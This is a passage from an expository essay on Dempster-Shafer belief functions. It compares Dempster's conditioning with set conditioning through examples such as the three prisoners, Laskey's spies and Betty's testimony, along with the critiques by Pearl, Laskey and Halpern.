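Another approach drops the link. In his 1976 book, Shafer took the plausibility of each value to be its likelihood divided by the largest likelihood. For 7 yes answers in 10, the value 0.7 has plausibility 1 and the value 0.5 has plausibility 0.117 / 0.267 = 0.44. He later rejected the method because it conflicts with Dempster's rule. For one yes and one no, the belief that p is at least 0.25 is 0.25 if we treat the answers as a single sample, but 0.5625 if we treat them separately and combine the results by Dempster's rule.

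Denœux (2020), in *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets*, removes the disagreement by treating the scaled likelihood as a single fuzzy set with a mass of 1. Values can belong to a fuzzy set to a degree. Combining two samples means multiplying these degrees and rescaling them so that the largest is 1. The yes gives p, the no gives 1 − p, and together they give 4p(1 − p), the same as the pooled sample. Combining with a full prior again gives Bayes' theorem. The paper covers finite lists of values and leaves continuous values to a companion paper.

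This version needs no unseen numbers and gives the same result however one divides the data. But the sample produces a single fuzzy set instead of Dempster's probability distribution over intervals, so a belief of 0.25 is no longer the probability of the states that establish the proposition. Cuzzolin criticises likelihood-based methods in general for using only a small part of what belief functions can express, since the belief functions they produce always have nested focal sets. He prefers to assign belief functions to the observations for each value of the parameter, which also avoids hidden variables.

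## Reading belief and plausibility as bounds on a probability

On Dempster's map, a random point falls on water with some definite chance between 0.24 and 0.44, and anyone who could see the hidden area could work out the exact figure. Many readers understand every belief function this way. They take Bel(A) and Pl(A) to be the least and greatest values that a correct but unknown probability distribution over the answers could give A. Dempster's terms "lower probability" and "upper probability" suggest this reading, and a theorem in his 1967 paper makes it exact. But when new information arrives, someone who takes the bounds literally will not update them as Dempster does.

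### The distributions between the bounds

A compatible probability is a distribution P over the answers with Bel(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Pl(A) for every proposition A. We only need to check the lower bounds, since P(not-A) ≥ Bel(not-A) implies P(A) ≤ Pl(A). Dempster proved that the compatible probabilities are exactly the distributions we get by splitting each focal set's mass among its members.

After rescaling, the source with five states had masses of 0.375 on {a}, 0.25 on {a, b}, 0.125 on {c} and 0.25 on Θ. The 0.375 has to go to a and the 0.125 to c. We can divide the 0.25 on {a, b} between a and b in any proportion, and the 0.25 on Θ among all three answers. Even splits give a probability of 0.583 to a and 0.208 each to b and c. Every split gives a compatible probability, since Bel(A) and Pl(A) are the least and the most probability that any split can give A.

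To show that there are no other compatible probabilities, Dempster ordered the answers and gave each focal set's whole mass to its first member in that order.

| Order of the answers | Mass on {a, b} goes to | Mass on Θ goes to | P(a), P(b), P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c or a, c, b | a | a | 0.875, 0, 0.125 |
| b, a, c or b, c, a | b | b | 0.375, 0.5, 0.125 |
| c, a, b | a | c | 0.625, 0, 0.375 |
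| c, b, a | b | c | 0.375, 0.25, 0.375 |

With m answers there are m! orders, so this method produces at most m! distributions. Here the six orders produce four different ones. The compatible probabilities form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also compatible. If we draw each distribution as a point in a triangle, with one corner for each answer, the compatible probabilities fill a four-sided region whose corners are the four distributions in the table. Under complete ignorance the region is the whole triangle, and for an ordinary probability distribution it is a single point.

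The proof that nothing outside this region is compatible uses bets. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if the answer is a, £4 if it is b and nothing if it is c. Its expected payment in pounds is

4 × P({a, b}) + 6 × P({a}),

which for a compatible P is at least 4 × 0.625 + 6 × 0.375 = 4.75. The order c, b, a, which starts with the lowest payment, brings both probabilities down to their limits at once, because it sends each mass to the lowest-paying answer available. The corner for that order therefore has an expected payment of exactly £4.75. The same argument works for every ticket, so no compatible probability ever falls below all the corners. But for any point outside the region, we can find a ticket on which it does fall below all of them, so that point is not compatible.

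### Dempster's hierarchy of convex sets

On the suggestion of the statistician Leonard Savage, Dempster compared his sets of compatible probabilities with other sets of distributions. He distinguished three classes of closed convex sets, where "closed" means that a set includes its own boundary. Each class contains the next:

- all closed convex sets of distributions
- the sets that we can describe completely by limits on the probabilities of propositions
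- the sets of compatible probabilities that come from a source.

The urn in which no colour makes up more than half of the balls shows that the two narrower classes differ. Bounds on the probabilities of propositions completely describe what is known about the urn, but no source produces those bounds, because one mass would have to be −1/2.

*Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) gives an example that only the widest class can express. Two bags hold 100 marbles each, and every marble is red, blue or yellow. We know that the first bag has at most 50 blue marbles and at most 50 yellow ones, and that the second has exactly as many blue as yellow. The two bags give the same limits for every proposition, including 0 to 0.5 for blue, 0 to 0.5 for yellow and 0 to 1 for red. A source with mass 1/2 on {red, blue} and 1/2 on {red, yellow} also gives these limits.

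Yet the bags differ for a gambler. A ticket that wins £1 on blue and loses £1 on yellow has an expected value of exactly zero for the second bag, but anything from −50p to +50p for the first. If we learn that the marble is not red, the probability of blue is exactly 1/2 for the second bag and anywhere from 0 to 1 for the first. Limits on the probabilities of propositions cannot record that two unknown probabilities are equal. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and critic of belief functions, also noted that they often cannot represent knowledge in the form of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of recovery under a given treatment (recalled in Gong and Meng, 2017, *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*).

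### Two ways to condition

Suppose we learn that the answer lies in R. Someone who reads the numbers as bounds will condition every compatible probability on R and take the smallest and largest results. Statisticians call this the generalized Bayes rule, and "set conditioning" is a convenient short name. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, proposed it as the definition of conditional belief. Writing R − A for the answers in R that are not in A, the limits are

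Bel(A given R) = Bel(A ∩ R) / (Bel(A ∩ R) + Pl(R − A))

Pl(A given R) = Pl(A ∩ R) / (Pl(A ∩ R) + Bel(R − A)).

They require Bel(R) to be positive, so that every compatible probability of R is positive. They also proved that the result is a belief function, which is not obvious. The formulas were not new, and the two authors found them in Dempster's 1967 paper, "lost in a welter of notation".

Dempster's conditioning instead removes the answers outside R from every image and rescales the remaining masses. Suppose we rule out a in the example above, so that R = {b, c}. The mass on {a, b} moves to {b}, which leaves 0.25 on {b}, 0.125 on {c} and 0.25 on {b, c}. Dividing these masses by their total, 0.625, gives b a belief of 0.4 and a plausibility of 0.8. Set conditioning gives b a lower limit of 0 / (0 + 0.375) = 0 and an upper limit of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8.

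The two lower limits differ because of the 0.25 on {a, b}. Dempster's conditioning gives all of it to b once a is impossible. Set conditioning allows for the possibility that it belonged to a, in which case it is removed along with a.

Dempster showed that his interval always lies within the wider one. The orderings give a short proof:

1. Put the answers in A ∩ R first, then the rest of R, then all the others.
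2. The corner for this order gives A ∩ R its greatest possible probability, Pl(A ∩ R). It also gives R its greatest possible probability, Pl(R), because every focal set that has an answer in R sends its mass there.
3. Under this distribution, the probability of A given R is therefore Pl(A ∩ R) / Pl(R), which is exactly Dempster's conditional plausibility.
4. Set conditioning takes the maximum over all compatible probabilities, including this one, so its upper limit is at least as high.
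5. The same argument for not-A shows that its lower limit is at least as low.

The proof also identifies the distributions that Dempster's conditioning keeps. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *Comment*, a reply to Gong and Meng, say that it discards every compatible probability except those that make the new information as likely as possible. In the example, these are the distributions that give {b, c} a probability of 0.625. The two corners that do so give b conditional probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, which are Dempster's two numbers. Augustin and Schollmeyer call this a very optimistic way to learn. The two methods agree when every focal set lies entirely inside R or entirely outside it, because there is then no mass that could go either inside or outside R.

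### Three prisoners

The best-known test of the two methods is an old probability puzzle, which Shafer tells about three prisoners named Art, Bob and Carl. One will die and the other two will go free. Suppose the prison drew lots, so each has a 1/3 probability of dying. The guard knows the result but may not tell Art his own fate. Art persuades him to name another prisoner who will go free, and the guard truthfully names Carl.

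The guard's choice of name is part of the question, so each possible answer has to specify who will die and whom the guard names.

| The lot fell on | Probability | Whom the guard could name | After he names Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 1/3 | Bob or Carl | Art will die |
| Bob | 1/3 | Carl | Bob will die |
| Carl | 1/3 | Bob | Impossible |

Dempster's conditioning removes the last state and rescales the other two, so Art's probability of dying rises from 1/3 to exactly 1/2.

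For set conditioning, let g be the probability that the guard names Carl if the lot fell on Art. Nothing in the story fixes g. The probability that Art will die, given that the guard named Carl, is

(g/3) / (g/3 + 1/3) = g / (1 + g).

As g runs from 0 to 1, this probability runs from 0 to 1/2. A guard who chooses evenly has g = 1/2, which gives 1/3, so Art learns nothing about his own fate from the answer. The probability 1/2 is correct only if the guard names Carl whenever he can.

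If the guard had named Bob, Dempster's conditioning would also have given 1/2, so Art could raise his probability of dying just by asking the question. Gong and Meng point out that the two results need incompatible assumptions, since the same guard cannot always prefer to name Carl and always prefer to name Bob. They turn this into a betting argument, in which a bettor uses Dempster's conditioning to price a ticket that pays £1 if Art dies. Before the guard speaks, the ticket is worth about 33p to her, so she sells one for 35p. Afterwards it is worth 50p to her, so she buys one for 45p. The two tickets cancel out, and she has lost 10p whatever the guard said and whoever dies. This is called a sure loss.

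Set conditioning avoids the loss, but it oddly widens Art's precise 1/3 to an interval from 0 to 1/2, whichever name he hears. Statisticians call this widening dilation. The interval also doesn't show that Art's probability can't be 0 after both answers. For example, if the guard always names Bob when he has a choice, Art's probability is 0 after hearing "Carl" but 1/2 after hearing "Bob".

Gong and Meng discuss a second example, from Andrew Gelman, in which both methods look bad. A boxer fights a wrestler, and nobody knows anything about their chances. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Dempster's conditioning gives the boxer a probability of exactly 1/2, although a coin toss is no evidence about a fight. Set conditioning leaves the boxer's probability anywhere from 0 to 1,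 but it widens the probability of heads from 1/2 to that same range.

### Learning from complete ignorance

Set conditioning has a more practical defect, since it can leave probabilities unchanged despite strong evidence. Halpern considers a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3. It lands heads in 66 of 99 tosses. Conditioning each distribution separately still gives a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3 for heads on the next toss, even though the result is 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, times as likely with the higher value. Dempster's method for samples would have the same defect if it used set conditioning. He begins with complete ignorance about the share p of people who would say yes, and set conditioning would leave p unrestricted after any sample that contained both answers.

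Halpern, as well as Augustin and Schollmeyer, describe a compromise between Dempster's conditioning and set conditioning. We choose a number α between 0 and 1 and keep only the distributions that give the observed event at least α times its greatest possible probability. With α = 1 this is Dempster's conditioning, and as α falls to 0 it becomes set conditioning. For the coin, any α above about one in 8.6 billion eliminates the lower value.

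The compromise still allows a certain loss in Art's case, however. The probability that the guard names Carl is (1 + g)/3, which is at most 2/3, so α = 0.9 keeps only values of g from 0.8 upwards. Art's probability of dying then lies between 0.444 and 0.5, and it would lie in the same interval if the guard had named Bob. Both intervals lie above 1/3, so a bettor can lose for certain, and this happens for every α above 0.75.

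### Bounds as betting rates

Whether dilation or sure loss is the worse fault depends on what the bounds are for. Peter Williams and Peter Walley influentially interpreted them as prices. Belief in A is the highest price at which someone would buy a ticket that pays £1 if A is true, and plausibility is the lowest price at which she would sell one. Given Mrs Johnson's report, she would pay up to 60p for a ticket on "Tony or Dick" and would not sell one for less than £1.

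The idea modifies an older argument for ordinary probability. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, required a person to name a single price for each ticket, at which she would both buy and sell. Unless her prices obey the rules of probability, an opponent can combine bets so that she is certain to lose money. Halpern notes that stock market traders have separate buying and selling prices. He reports that if we allow this, work by Cedric Smith and Williams shows that a person's prices are rational exactly when they are the lower and upper limits of some set of distributions. This still rules out paying 40p for a ticket on each of the three suspects, because the tickets would cost £1.20 and together pay £1.

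Separate prices also fit how people bet. Halpern describes a bag of 100 marbles, 30 red and 70 blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution allows both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. A cautious bettor who compares the lowest possible probabilities has both preferences, because these are 0.3 for red and 0 for blue, but 0.7 for "blue or yellow" and 0.3 for "red or yellow".

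A bettor can accept dilation much more easily than a sure loss. Art's interval of 0 to 1/2 means only that she would pay nothing for a ticket on his death and would not sell one for less than 50p, so she stays out of the market until she learns more. Gong and Meng observe that the priorities are reversed for someone who uses the interval to estimate a true but unknown probability. An estimate that widens whatever is observed is frustrating, but two sound estimation procedures quite often give intervals that do not overlap. Walley recommended set conditioning, and Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, notes that dilation is the only one of Gong and Meng's anomalies that can arise in a theory built on avoiding sure loss.

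The betting reading gives no reason to single out belief functions, though. Rational prices can come from any closed convex set of probabilities, including the one in the urn example, which no source produces. Augustin and Schollmeyer find no natural meaning in this approach even for the inequality for two propositions, let alone for Shafer's full third axiom. Shafer objects that the account leaves out the evidence. It describes a person who already has prices but doesn't explain what kind of evidence would justify 60p rather than 40p, so it offers little help to someone assessing Mrs Johnson's report.

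### Two notions of belief

Fagin and Halpern accept two readings of belief. It can be a generalized probability, where the numbers are lower limits over a set of distributions, or a representation of evidence. The first reading goes with set conditioning, and the second with Dempster's rule of combination, which includes Dempster's conditioning as a special case.

The difference is clearest with two sources. Suppose two weather offices each establish that tomorrow's chance of rain is at least 0.6. Dempster's rule would combine these bounds into 0.84, but the true chance may be exactly 0.6, in which case both offices are right and 0.84 is wrong. Now suppose two independent witnesses, each reliable with probability 0.6, say that it rained yesterday. Here 0.84 is correct because it is the probability that at least one of them is reliable. Augustin and Schollmeyer quote Shafer's 1990 warning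 that "a probability-bound interpretation is incompatible with Dempster's rule for combining belief functions".

Smets complained that too many authors use Dempster's conditioning for upper and lower probabilities without justifying it. *Updating with Belief Functions, Ordinal Conditioning Functions and Possibility Measures* (2013) describes this conditioning as hard to justify for upper and lower probabilities, but derivable from intuitive axioms when belief measures certainty. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) accepts the conditioning without the combination rule.

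Fagin and Halpern acknowledge that the order in which we learn two facts can change the result of set conditioning. This can happen if we keep only the new bounds after each fact and forget the set of distributions behind them. Dempster's conditioning gives the same result in either order. Keeping the whole set also avoids the problem, but a set of distributions can be much harder to store and compute with than a belief function.

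### Shafer's reply

Shafer rejects the reading as bounds for evidence like Betty's testimony that a limb fell on his car. The compatible probabilities all give a fallen limb at least 0.9, and he asks what these probabilities would be probabilities of. They are not frequencies, because the 0.9 describes witnesses, not fallen limbs. We could imagine many Bettys reporting many fallen limbs, at least 90% of them real, but that story has nothing to do with the evidence. They are not beliefs either, since he sees no reason for beliefs to be additive when they are not based on frequencies. He concludes that the set of compatible probabilities has "no conceptual significance" in such a case. Smets adds that anyone who claims that a distribution over the answers exists is already claiming some information about them.

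This argument does not cover the prisoners, where the lottery gives real frequencies. Shafer replies that the puzzle is just as much a problem for Bayesians. A Bayesian who considers only who will die, and conditions on the fact that Carl will go free, also gets 1/2. To do better, she has to include the guard's statement in her model and find a value for g. Shafer thinks she has no good Bayesian argument if she has no evidence about the guard's habits.

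In his view, conditioning is strictly legitimate only under a protocol, a rule fixed in advance for what one may learn and when. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, illustrates how restrictive this is with three yes-or-no observations. They define 256 events, but someone who learns the results one at a time can reach only 15 states of knowledge, counting the start and the end, so she could not have learned the other events. Without a protocol, we need at least an assurance that nobody chose the information in a biased way. The guard's choice was biased, because every statement he was willing to make left Art among those who might die.

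Dempster's rule requires the same absence of bias, which is part of what Shafer means by independence, so he concludes that the rule does not apply to Art either. It might apply if the three equal probabilities had another origin, for instance if they belonged to three codes in which an intercepted message would read "Art", "Bob" or "Carl". But if the prison really drew lots, Shafer concedes that we are essentially in the domain of probability bounds. Fagin and Halpern's interval of 0 to 1/2 is then the best available answer for a prisoner who knows nothing about the guard. The lottery and the coded message have the same masses, so nobody can tell from the masses alone whether Dempster's conditioning is safe.

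## Keeping the source's probabilities after the evidence arrives

A lottery and a coded message can have the same masses and still need different treatment, so we have to ask where the probabilities of the states came from and why they should still hold after the evidence arrives. Shafer gave Betty a probability of 0.9 of being reliable, based on his experience with other witnesses. When she told him that a limb had fallen on his car, he kept the 0.9. The content of her statement doesn't change this probability as long as the statement is possible.

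Every application of Dempster's construction keeps the probabilities that someone assigned to the states without looking at the evidence. The only change is that states the evidence rules out are dropped and the probabilities of the rest increase in proportion. In Dempster's models for samples, this means treating the unseen numbers as uniformly distributed even after people have answered.

### Fisher's version of the step

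The step comes from Fisher's fiducial argument. Fisher worked with continuous measurements, but a simpler case shows his reasoning. Suppose a scale always errs by 2 kg, reading too high or too low with probability 1/2 each. It shows 82 kg for a man, so he weighs 80 kg if it read too high and 84 kg if it read too low. Fisher would keep the same probabilities for the errors after seeing the reading and conclude that each weight has probability 1/2, without a prior for the man's weight.

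Dempster kept the reasoning but relaxed the requirement that each error match exactly one weight. Shafer describes both men as "continuing to believe" the original probabilities.

A Bayesian would agree about the man's weight only if 80 kg and 84 kg had been equally probable beforehand. If men of 80 kg are twice as common as men of 84 kg, the probability that the scale read too high rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Most statisticians sided with Fisher's critics. John Tukey, a leading statistician at Princeton, tried to organize Fisher's fiducial arguments in a series of lectures in 1958 and wrote in his notes, "I see no justified general conclusions."

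### A message in a randomly chosen code

In *Constructive Probability*, Shafer defended keeping the source's probabilities with a story in which a sender picks a code at random and a receiver decodes the text with every code on the list. The sender's statement is true whichever code he picks, so chance determines what the text means but does not affect which answer is true.

Before the text arrives, the receiver naturally gives each code its known probability. Once it arrives, the receiver can decode it, so "the sender used this code" amounts to "the statement was A". Shafer thinks it is still natural to keep the old probability. He compares the receiver to non-Bayesian statisticians, who often base their conclusions on the probabilities of a random draw after they have seen its result. He admits that one could instead treat the sender's true statement as an unknown parameter in a statistical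 model, but he doubts that such a model would be very useful without other evidence about the statement.

Shafer and Tversky (1985), in *Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment*, made that condition explicit. The receiver has no other evidence about the possible statements, and so has "no reason to change the probabilities". They also described a simpler device for thinking about witnesses, a machine that broadcasts only truths in one mode and is completely unpredictable in the other. Suppose it broadcasts two messages, and switches permanently to the unpredictable mode with probability 0.1 before the first and 0.2 before the second. Both messages are then trustworthy with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, only the first with probability 0.18, and neither with probability 0.1. This models an argument in several steps, each of which makes the conclusion more specific and adds a new chance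 of error.

Shafer took another example from the eighteenth-century mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert. In a concrete version, everyone on the night shift has a key to the safe. A device that tells the truth with probability 0.7 and otherwise lies reports that Smith is on the night shift. If it told the truth, Smith has a key. If it lied, he is not on the night shift, but he may have a key for some other reason. The argument that he has a key is therefore sound with probability 0.7, and there is no argument that he lacks one. Shafer contrasts this probability that an argument is sound with the Bayesian probability that an assertion is true.

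### Probability judgement as a comparison

Shafer meant the coded messages only as a standard of comparison. In his view, people construct probabilities by deciding which example on a scale their evidence most resembles, rather than finding them ready-made in the world or in their own minds. The Bayesian scale consists of games in which known chances generate the truth, and the scale for belief functions consists of the coded messages.

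Shafer and Tversky call the two theories languages. Each has a vocabulary (its range of numbers), a semantics (the examples that give the numbers their meaning) and a syntax (its rules for combining judgements). They think the more suitable language may depend on the problem. Tversky's test was to compare individual analyses and see which was more insightful.

Shafer's *Two Theories of Probability* (1981) shows how much judgement this involves, using the question of which part of his house came first. He assessed his neighbour's story about the quarry office by giving 0.2 to the old man's hesitant memory and 0.4 to his own inference that an office would have had a concrete floor, then multiplying them to get 0.08. He gave 0.98 for the footing under the partition because he had looked at it and seen no crack. He tried to justify this number by saying that at least 98% of such perceptions must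 be right, but then called this a strained metaphor, because there is no real class of such perceptions.

Shafer's slides on the house also contain a Bayesian analysis. He based his prior on the evidence that the partition had been an outside wall, then judged, for example, that seeing no crack was 100 times as likely if the partition stood on the concrete floor. He gives 0.98 as the result of both the belief-function and the Bayesian analysis. The first is correct, but his Bayesian inputs give about 0.9998. With either number, the concrete part almost certainly came first.

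However, Laskey (1987), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, pointed out that comparing a problem to Shafer's examples justifies his method only if we have a good reason to treat the examples themselves as he does. This brings back the question of whether to keep the source's probabilities.

### Bayes' theorem and the witness

Suppose we know more about Betty's situation. Limbs have fallen on 1 in 100 cars like Shafer's, and a reliable witness reports a fallen limb exactly when there is one. An unreliable witness reports one with probability 0.5, whether or not it is there. Betty reports a fallen limb. She is reliable and makes this report with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and she is unreliable and makes it with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she is reliable is now

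0.009 / (0.009 + 0.05) = 0.15.

In general, if a reliable witness makes the report with probability a and an unreliable one with probability b, a prior reliability of r becomes

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b).

Unless r is 0 or 1, this equals r only when a = b. For any source, Bayes' theorem leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged only if the evidence was equally probable in every state.

| Probability that an unreliable Betty reports a fallen limb | Probability that she is reliable, given the report | Probability that a limb fell, given the report |
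|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.479 |
| 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.901 |
| 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The error can go in either direction. The top row fits someone who answers "Did a limb fall on my car?" by guessing. If Betty brings up the limb unprompted, the lower rows are more realistic, because a confused or careless person would rarely happen to say this out of thousands of possible things. Keeping 0.9 would then be about right or even too low.

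One remedy is to treat the rate of 1 in 100 as a separate source and combine it with Betty's testimony by Dempster's rule. This gives 0.083 for her reliability and 0.092 for a fallen limb, both lower than any of the Bayesian values in the table. Bayes' theorem would give the same values if an unreliable Betty were certain to report a fallen limb. The mapping specifies only that she could make the report if she were unreliable, and the rule gives that possibility full weight however improbable the report would be in that case.

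### Nineteen alibis

Shafer's example of a rooming house makes the step harder to defend. The police trace a burglar to a house with five roomers, and a detective gives support of 0.95 to the proposition that one of them did it. Two roomers then produce airtight alibis. With belief functions, the whole 0.95 transfers to the other three. Shafer compares this with an analysis in which the five roomers are equally likely to be the burglar and the probability that one of them did it is at least 0.95. In that analysis, the lower bound for the remaining three after the alibis is 0.92.

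The gap grows with the number of roomers. If there are twenty and nineteen have alibis, belief functions give 0.95 to the last one, while the lower bound falls to 0.49. By Bayes' theorem, the alibis are evidence against the trace, because if the trace was right, the chance that the burglar would be this particular roomer was only 1/20, whereas if it was wrong, all nineteen were innocent anyway. With belief functions, the probability stays at 0.95 through nineteen alibis and drops to 0 with the twentieth, when the trace can no longer be right.

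Shafer considers it an advantage of belief functions that the result does not depend on the number of roomers, since the other figures would change if someone claimed unequal prior chances. This is a fair objection to the exact value of 0.49, but under any reasonable way of spreading suspicion over twenty people, it is surprising that nineteen of them can prove their innocence. A detective who remained as confident in the trace as before would be ignoring this.

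### Two spies with the same belief function

Both of these objections use a prior for the answer. Laskey found an objection that holds for any prior. In one of Laskey's examples, a spy tries to find out whether the enemy will attack at dawn. She learns that it will, learns that it won't, or cannot tell. She then encodes her finding with code 1, which has probability 1/3, or code 2, which has probability 2/3, and sends the word BANANA. Laskey's other example changes only code 1.

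| The spy's finding | Code 1 | Code 2 | Altered code 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | APPLE | APPLE | APPLE |
| No attack | CHERRY | BANANA | BANANA |
| Could not tell | BANANA | CHERRY | BANANA |

With the original codes, BANANA means "could not tell" in code 1 and "no attack" in code 2. Belief in "no attack" is therefore 2/3, the probability of code 2, and the remaining 1/3 is uncommitted. With the altered code 1, BANANA can mean either "no attack" or "could not tell", so decoding it with code 1 still establishes nothing and the belief function is unchanged.

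A Bayesian starts with prior odds of a to 1 that the spy found "no attack" rather than "could not tell". With the original codes, a spy who found "no attack" sends BANANA only under code 2, which has probability 2/3, and a spy who found "could not tell" sends it only under code 1, which has probability 1/3. Receiving BANANA therefore doubles the odds to 2a to 1. With the altered code 1, a spy who found "no attack" sends BANANA under either code, so the odds triple to 3a to 1. The Bayesian is therefore more confident of "no attack" in the altered case, unless already certain of what the spy found. The Bayesian's probability for "no attack" equals the belief of 2/3 only if a = 1 with the original codes and a = 2/3 with the altered ones.

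A theorem that Laskey credits to a 1982 paper by Peter Williams explains the first match. Suppose the sender chooses the code independently of the statement, and each code decodes the text to just one statement. The probability that a particular code produced this text is then the code's probability times the prior probability of the statement it decodes to. If all the possible statements were equally probable beforehand, the prior cancels out, so every code keeps its probability and the mass on A equals the posterior probability that the statement was "the answer is in A". Unequal priors can make a large difference. If a spy is nine times as likely to learn nothing as to find "no attack", the probability that she found "no attack" is 2/11, or 0.18, not 2/3.

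Laskey adds that, on this reading, Dempster's rule also assumes that learning one sender's statement gives us no information about another's. She considers this assumption untenable. If two truthful spies watch the same camp, one cannot report "attack" while the other reports "no attack", so learning what one found changes what we should expect from the other.

One could reply that each code in Shafer's story has a single decoding, and that the altered code breaks this condition. Laskey notes that Shafer would then have to explain why the text bears on the attack only through the choice of code in one case and not in the other. Her two examples show that when a state does not guarantee "no attack", the degree of belief in "no attack" does not depend on how probable "no attack" is in that state.

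### Whether there is a prior to use

Shafer's main reply is that the probabilities a Bayesian needs may not exist. We can ask how often limbs fall on cars, but there may be no sensible class of cases that gives a probability for what a spy will find or for what an unreliable Betty would say. On his constructive view, a number with no evidence behind it does not improve the analysis. According to Laskey, the implications of a full probability model matter to a Bayesian even if nobody has specified the model, while Shafer sees no reason to respect the implications of a model that it makes no sense to specify.

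Shafer also argues that people usually cannot anticipate their evidence. He first thought of a separate foundation under his partition while he was inspecting it, so he had no earlier distribution that included this possibility and could be conditioned on what he saw. In practice, Bayesians also divide their evidence into old and new after they have all of it.

Shafer's other reply is that Bayesians also keep some probabilities, and that this takes a judgement. In his 1763 essay, Thomas Bayes considered a case in which an event has already happened or failed to happen, and we then learn something about it. For example, a dealer puts a card face down and says that it is red. Before he speaks, the fair price for a bet on hearts that is called off if the card is black is 1/2. To keep 1/2 as the probability of hearts after he speaks, we have to judge that his decision to tell us did not depend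 on the suit beyond its colour. That judgement is wrong if he tends to announce the colour when the card is a heart and keep quiet when it is a diamond. Shafer calls this a fiducial-type judgement of independence and, as in his reply to Seidenfeld, counts it as part of the analysis in both theories.

The comparison is fair, but keeping Betty's 0.9 demands more. The Bayesian has to judge that the way she learned a fact was not misleading. Someone who keeps the 0.9 also has to judge that what Betty said has no bearing on whether Betty is reliable. The argument from missing priors is stronger for the neighbour's memory than for the rooming house, where the known number of roomers gives a rough idea of how surprising the alibis are.

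Shafer's method can take the content of a report into account. He assesses an item of evidence by comparing it with past items that had "the same claim on my credence", so he could compare Betty only with witnesses who reported something equally surprising. That would answer the objection, but the resulting number would already reflect how rare fallen limbs are, and combining it with the rate of 1 in 100 would count their rarity twice.

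### Belief as the probability of a proof

Judea Pearl proposed reading Bel(A) as a "probability of provability", the ordinary probability that the evidence, together with what we know, logically proves A. This reading fits both of Laskey's spy examples well. In each, the message proves "no attack" if and only if the spy used code 2, so the probability of a proof is 2/3, even though "no attack" is more probable in one example than in the other.

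Pearl meant the description as a criticism. He thought we should care much more about the probability that A is true given the evidence than about the probability that the evidence implies A. Shafer replied that we use belief functions when we cannot construct a convincing probability of the truth. He was also uneasy about the description because it suggests that the link between states and answers is permanent, whereas Betty's statement creates it for only one occasion.

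Pearl's reading does not settle which probability of a proof to use. If an unreliable Betty would report a limb half the time, the probability that a proof exists is 0.9 before she speaks and 0.15 afterwards. Enrique Ruspini, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, chose the later number. His model has a single distribution over Betty's reliability, the limb and her statement, and he calculates belief from the probability that she is reliable given her statement. Shafer objected that the model needs probabilities for the limb and for the statement that are "purely fictional" when no evidence supports them. But he agreed that anyone who includes them must take them into account when judging Betty. He also granted that if we had evidence for all of them, Pearl's objection would be cogent, because we could calculate the probability that a limb fell.

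### Probabilities that nobody can beat

In *Constructive Probability*, Shafer said that someone who bets on propositions at the rate Bel(A), over a long series of independent coded messages on different questions, will at least break even, provided her choice of bets has nothing to do with the truth or with which codes came up. He later gave a more precise account of what it means to go on believing a probability.

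In the 1990s Shafer and the mathematician Vladimir Vovk began to rebuild probability theory on betting games. One player announces probabilities, another bets against them, and the outcomes decide who wins. Believing the probabilities means expecting that no simple betting strategy will multiply the money it risks by a large factor. Shafer traces the idea to the nineteenth-century economist and philosopher Augustin Cournot, who held that probability is connected to the world only through the principle that an event of very small probability will not happen.

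Shafer applied this to belief functions in *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010). When he keeps his probability of 0.9 after Betty has spoken, he judges that her statement would not help an opponent beat it. Dempster's rule extends this judgement to several sources, requiring that none of them provide information that would help anyone beat the probabilities behind the others.

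On this account, a person with the right information can show that keeping the source's probabilities was a mistake. Suppose a long series of witnesses, each reliable with probability 0.9, answer yes-or-no questions about events that happen 1 time in 100. Unreliable witnesses guess. Someone who keeps 0.9 after every answer will sell, for 10p, a ticket that pays £1 if the witness was unreliable. An opponent who buys only when the answer is "yes" receives about 85p per ticket on average. Buying tickets regardless of the answer would gain nothing on average, because witnesses who answer "no" are reliable with probability 0.947 and the average over all answers is still 0.9.

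So for these witnesses, the judgement behind keeping the source's probabilities is false. For Betty, who mentioned the limb unprompted, an opponent would need to know how often careless people invent fallen limbs.
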